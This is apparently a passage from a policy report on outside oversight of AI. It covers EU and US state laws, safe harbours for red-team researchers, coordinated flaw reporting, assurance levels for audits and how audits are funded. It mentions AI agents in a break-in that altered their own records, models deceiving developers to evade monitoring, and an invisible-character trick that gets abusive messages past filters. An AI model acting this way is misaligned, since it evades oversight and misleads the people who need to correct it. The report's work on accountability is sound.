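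The Commission has enforced Article 40, but slowly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, more than two years after the law began to apply to X. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data; the others concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that the Commission opened a review of the DSA on 4 December 2026, which will also consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement. Researchers could use the review to ask for clearer rules on AI services.

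### Who writes the standards

Much of the detail on how to comply with the AI Act is in technical standards rather than the Act itself. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and standards specify how to test for this. If a company follows a standard approved for this purpose, authorities assume it meets the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" makes it much harder for outsiders who think the standard is too weak to make their case.

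Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the Commission's request, and national standards organisations vote on them. European-level groups representing consumers and workers can join the discussions and give opinions but can't vote. They can also take part through their national organisations, if they have people with the time and technical knowledge to attend years of meetings. Companies can pay staff to do this, but a campaign group with one technical expert would have to give up much of its other work.

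Outsiders can also give input on standards through the advisory forum, which the Commission must consult when it prepares requests for standards and when it drafts "common specifications", the rules it can write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. But the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are permanent members of the forum, and the consultation comes before the experts settle the technical details. A group could persuade the Commission to ask for a standard on bias testing and still have little say over which test the standard requires.

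Outsiders have also had trouble reading finished standards, which the standards bodies sell. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of two non-profits that had asked for free access to safety standards for toys. The court held that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The ruling should help anyone who wants to check an AI product against a standard, but it doesn't give them a role in writing the standards.

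### California's SB 53

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none only has to say so. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. These rules give outsiders documents to compare, as the Midas Project did, but no access to the evidence behind them.

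In one respect SB 53 is more open than the EU's law. Members of the public, and not only companies, can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow, though, and covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
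3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these definitions leave out. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries, so the third definition doesn't apply. The fourth might, because some agents altered their own records and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that gradually worsened thousands of users' delusions would almost certainly fall outside all four definitions.

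Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't get these reports through California's open-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary, which should show whether companies report anything but probably not which ones do. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the transparency rules, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

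SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect outside researchers, so an evaluator who is embedded at a company but not employed by it would have to rely on contract terms or other laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days.

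The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish yearly reports. That could give outsiders a more specialised contact than an emergency agency, if the state hires people who understand AI. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no whistleblower section, so employees would depend on New York's general labour law.

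### Audit bills and federal pre-emption

Neither state's law, as enacted, requires an independent audit. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Supporters of audits have so far had to accept publication requirements instead. These cost companies less and need fewer qualified auditors, but they leave the companies' own accounts unchecked.

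A national law could override even these publication rules, which is known as federal "pre-emption". In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to override many of them. The order can't cancel SB 53 or RAISE by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Congress is now less likely to simply remove the states' rules, but it could still strike a bargain that replaces them with national ones. Outsiders could gain or lose from that, depending on what companies would have to publish.

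## Protection, access and funding that outsiders would need

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all leave a company free to close the account of a researcher who tests its chatbot. Researchers have proposed promises, institutions and funds that would make outside work safer and better. Few have been seriously tried in AI, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as software security and accounting.

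### Safe harbours

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write hate speech or help someone make a weapon has to ask it to. Companies' terms of service usually forbid such requests, even from researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images.

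Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects, so some researchers choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone deterred altogether, so nobody knows how much research the bans prevent.

The terms are also hard to interpret. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI also prohibited predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their personal traits or profile. Read literally, this rule could stop a researcher from checking ChatGPT for the kind of bias ProPublica looked for in COMPAS.

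A lawsuit is less likely but more expensive. In the United States, a company can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over unauthorised access to a computer, or under copyright law over breaking a digital lock. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer a safe harbour with two parts. In the legal part, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and waives terms that would forbid their work. Researchers must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, and Meta and Anthropic had reserved that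 power for themselves.

The technical part protects researchers' accounts. A company could give researchers a proper way to appeal account closures and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It could also let universities and non-profits decide who gets access, and hold each institution responsible for any misuse by its researchers. Meta has similarly shared social media data through the University of Michigan. But a company could pick only friendly institutions, and journalists and volunteers might not belong to an institution at all.

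Protecting researchers from losing their accounts may matter more than promising not to sue them. In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office had found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms.

Companies object that criminals would pose as researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal part, because a court would look at what the person did, and someone who sold a method for getting malware out of a chatbot wouldn't qualify. It is a stronger objection to the technical part, because a company may have to decide within hours whether a stranger asking 500 questions about nerve agents is a scientist. Advance registration would help, but it would require staff to review applications.

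A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, even for testing, so governments would have to make their own exceptions.

According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), several companies had widened their protections by February 2025, but none offered everything in the proposal.

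| Company | What it offered outside researchers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for research on model flaws and some academic safety research | Unclear scope |
| Anthropic | Rewards for new ways around its safeguards in high-risk fields such as biological weapons | Narrow range of flaws |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test its models | No explicit legal promise |
| Google | Rewards and legal protection for security research | Other safety research left out |
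| Meta | Rewards and legal protection for security research | Other safety research left out; Meta alone judged good faith |
| Inflection, Midjourney | No safe harbour found in the 2024 review | Everything |

OpenAI widened its terms in response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, but it is unknown whether researchers then did more or bolder work.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, published standard terms for AI research. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if someone else sues (HackerOne, 2026). The terms cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A firm with a tutoring service built on OpenAI's model could therefore invite people to test the service, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from objecting to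 attacks on the underlying model.

HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. The company's older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, suggests that uptake may be slow. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that, more than three years after the older safe harbour launched, 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29 percent) included it.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Checking a chatbot for racial bias, for example, may not count as looking for a security flaw. Klyman and colleagues want lawmakers to require safe harbours if companies don't offer them. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice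 have already made a similar promise.

### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

A researcher who may lawfully look for flaws still needs somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that did mention them, reports about theft of the model were within scope 90 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for harmful output, 27 percent for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and 17 percent for made-up answers.

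Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned harmful content. The companies are therefore least likely to invite reports about the kind of failure that most often makes the news. One reason is that a tendency to invent facts has no clear fix, unlike a stolen password.

Many AI flaws also affect more than one company. Piao and colleagues mention researchers who found that a single invisible character in a text could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. The researchers told the companies but got little response, and most companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

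In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a shared system for such cases, which Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise. Suppose a researcher finds that an invisible character gets abusive messages past a chatbot's filter. Under the plan, the report would go through these steps:

1. The researcher fills in a standard form stating which system has the flaw, when the test took place, how to reproduce the result and which policy it breaks. The form also gives a failure rate, for example 140 of 200 test messages.
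2. The report goes to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which works out who else may have the same flaw.
3. The center alerts the other developers, the sites that host their models and the companies that build products on them. A product maker could strip out invisible characters straight away, without waiting for the developer.
4. The center sets a publication date and considers requests for more time.
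5. After the delay, it tells the public.

Without such a center, the researcher might tell only the first company. If that company fixed the flaw and announced it, attackers would learn what to try on the others.

Software security has worked roughly this way for decades. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled flaws that affect several companies' software since 1988. Piao and colleagues cite research showing that paying for reports brings in more of them, often for less than companies spend on finding flaws themselves. But software makers can usually write a patch, whereas an AI developer may reduce a jailbreak's success rate without removing it. A 90-day deadline could then pass with the flaw still usable. And nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

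Companies worry that criminals will use what researchers publish, and they are right about exact instructions, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. The center could publish each flaw's type and severity but withhold the prompt. Keeping everything secret would be worse, because criminals can find flaws themselves and customers wouldn't know to protect themselves. The center would also need very good security, because its files would contain working attacks on many companies.

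Rivals can share this sort of information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through an industry non-profit to detect competitors who copy their models. All three benefit from stopping the copying. But a report that one company's chatbot encourages self-harm gives its rivals an advantage, so an independent body would be a safer place to send it.

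### Turning auditing into a profession

Safe harbours and flaw reports help people who work from the outside, but audits need access to confidential records and somebody to vouch for the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and all 13 gave auditors access to confidential information. Ten used third-party auditors, a category that here includes government inspectors. In six of those ten, the audited company chose and paid the auditor, and all six required the auditor to be accredited, meaning approved by an official body.

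Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client, and the Karachi factory's auditors were accredited. The evidence for checking auditors' work is better. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors, mostly foreign, whom it couldn't. The auditors weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so differences between countries may explain part of the result.

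A similar board for AI could set rules on conflicts of interest. Enron's auditor had also sold it consulting services, and other studies found that auditors were more lenient with clients who might buy something else from them. The board could bar evaluators from judging a training process they are also paid to improve. It could also require companies to change auditors from time to time, since inspectors in almost 17,000 supply-chain audits were more lenient at sites they had visited before. However, AI has few auditors to rotate.

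Such a board would also need to protect access. A study of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that its inspections for clients had missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and the interviews beforehand. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may approach freely creates a similar risk.

Most of the 76 experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce large-scale risks. The share who agreed ranged from 62 to 87 percent across four kinds of risk. They were judging audits that were legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Fewer than 8 percent of the experts worked in industry.

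### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both report no serious problems and deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor could examine.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
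| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting in the areas sampled | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and any record or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
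| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though possible by late 2027 with enough investment. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits.

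By these definitions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look like AAL-1. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI selected what Apollo could see.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company's other systems. An audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have found it well protected and missed the internal research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later. They also want auditors to state which changes would make their conclusions out of date, such as a new tool or a relaxed filter.

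Companies' strongest objections concern trade secrets and security. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person a thief could target. An auditor who works for several rivals could also carry ideas between them, even unintentionally.

Other industries manage similar risks. When two companies plan to merge, a "clean team" may study secrets that it can't share with the people running either business. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, use its monitored computers and face penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without revealing the tests to the company. So far they have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

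These precautions answer much of the objection, but they make audits slower and more expensive. They also give a company a respectable reason to refuse almost any request. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should report this and count it against the company, as financial auditors can. A neutral body would settle disputes over whether a justification is adequate.

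### Licensed private verifiers

A bolder proposal would make auditors something like private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed firm, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let companies use certification by such a body as a defence in some lawsuits.

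Private firms could pay salaries that governments can't and change their rules faster than a legislature can. But they might compete by being lenient. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car emissions tests, which found that owners chose lenient inspectors and avoided stations that had failed their cars.

Supporters can reply that the government would revoke the licence of any firm whose clients caused harm. This could work for frequent, countable harms such as fraud, but it would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lenient verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. After ten years, the lenient firm would have about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of a clean record, compared with 99 percent for the strict firm. The government couldn't tell them apart by their results, so it would have to inspect their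 work, which takes the expertise it had hoped to hire.

A legal defence for certified companies could also end lawsuits before the companies have to disclose their records. Lawsuits have forced AI companies to reveal records that no auditor had published. With fewer such disclosures, the public would depend even more on the verifier.

### Paying for independent work

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. For AI, the simplest source of money would be a levy on providers that a public body collects and spends. American listed companies already pay a fee to fund the board that oversees their auditors, though they still hire the auditors themselves.

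The cost of these audits is manageable. If 30 providers each had one AAL-1 audit a year, the total would be $9 million to $18 million on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. A levy based on revenue would work better than a flat fee, which Google would hardly notice but which could ruin a small company. A rate of 0.01 percent would raise $15 million from an industry with $150 billion in revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $5 million, and one with $20 million would pay $2,000.

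A levy removes a company's power to drop an auditor it dislikes, but the industry could still lobby to lower the rate or influence who runs the fund. Legislators could reduce these risks by fixing the rate for several years and keeping companies off the panel that assigns auditors. Pooled donations from foundations are quicker to set up than a levy but less secure.

Public computing power would help researchers inspect the inner workings of models whose weights are public, without relying on an account that a company could suspend. By July 2025 DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had released the weights of their most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource shares computing power and other resources with researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest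 that it could also help decide who gets protected access to closed models.

Computing power alone doesn't provide access to closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders who test them need to pay for queries, and free credits from the company make them dependent on it. A public fund could buy credits at the normal price and distribute them without consulting the company about the research. A $5 million fund would pay for only 12 investigations the size of METR's at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days.

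### How far automated tools can stretch experts

AI agents can already do part of an auditor's work. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the flaws that Liu and Yang planted in their medical models, but it also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw.

Suppose a regulator used such a tool on 100 similar models, ten of which had a serious flaw. At those rates, the tool would flag about ten flawed models and 79 of the other 90. Only one flagged model in nine would have a serious flaw. If an expert needed four hours to check each flagged model, the checks would take about 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work. That is much faster than auditing all 100 models by hand, but the number of experts would still limit the number of audits.

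Missed flaws are harder to deal with, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. In *AuditBench*, the best tool failed to identify the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs, and a clean result might reasonably reassure a regulator. Automated tools therefore suit broad searches for known problems and repeat checks after each update. People should still choose what to look for and read a random sample of the cases the tool has cleared.

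### Answering reports and verifying declarations

If safe harbours and reporting forms succeed, regulators will receive many more reports. Raji and colleagues found evidence from other fields that such reports are worth reading. Complaints about American nursing homes, for example, predicted the homes' later inspection results. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complained less about bad streets, so an AI regulator would have to seek out groups that rarely report problems.

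At two hours each, 5,000 reports a year would take 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time staff. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 staff. Standard forms would speed up sorting, and the office could prioritise reports that include a failure rate and clear steps for reproducing the flaw. It could hire less specialised staff for the first reading and keep its engineers for the reports that pass it. Even a short reply would help outsiders decide whether to collect more evidence or take the matter elsewhere.

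The November 2026 open letter asks the EU to go further and verify providers' self-declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as the three advocacy organisations behind the letter. The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

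One of their two example claims is much harder to verify than the other. The AI Office could check a company's test results by rerunning a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues include this in AAL-2, and the Commission already has the legal power to demand access.

Checking a company's use of computing power is much harder. An auditor would compare the training the company has declared with what its chips could have done. If 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, the company used 3 million chip-days, and if its declared work accounts for only 2 million, the auditor would ask about the rest. But the company keeps its own chip records, so a dishonest company could alter them or leave out a data centre. Reliable checks need logs that reveal tampering, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3 and above. The EU could therefore start verifying test results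 now and pay for research on verifying computing power.

### Would governments put off hiring their own experts?

Brundage and colleagues present private auditing partly as a way to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill. A finance minister could easily take that as a reason not to fund more staff at the AI Office. Well-funded audit firms would also compete with the Office for the same specialists.

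A regulator that lacks expertise, or doesn't use it, can fail to benefit from outside work. New York City's hiring law produced independent audits, but the responsible department overlooked most of the potential problems that state auditors noticed in them.

Face recognition is a more encouraging case. Raji and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested the technology for years without measuring how it performed on different groups. After *Gender Shades*, the institute measured this and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Once outsiders had pointed out what to measure, the government had a laboratory that could measure it across the industry.

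Governments can require this combination when they spend public money. Farid Johnson, of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that the 2025 flaw-reporting plan calls for governments to favour AI systems that outsiders have evaluated. Officials who buy these systems must still be able to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

A regulator that relies on private audits should also have some of them repeated, as in Gujarat. If there were 30 AAL-1 audits a year and one in five were repeated, hiring another firm for the six repeats would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices. That would be enough to pay 15 to 30 specialists the top salary in the AI Office's 2025 advertisements.
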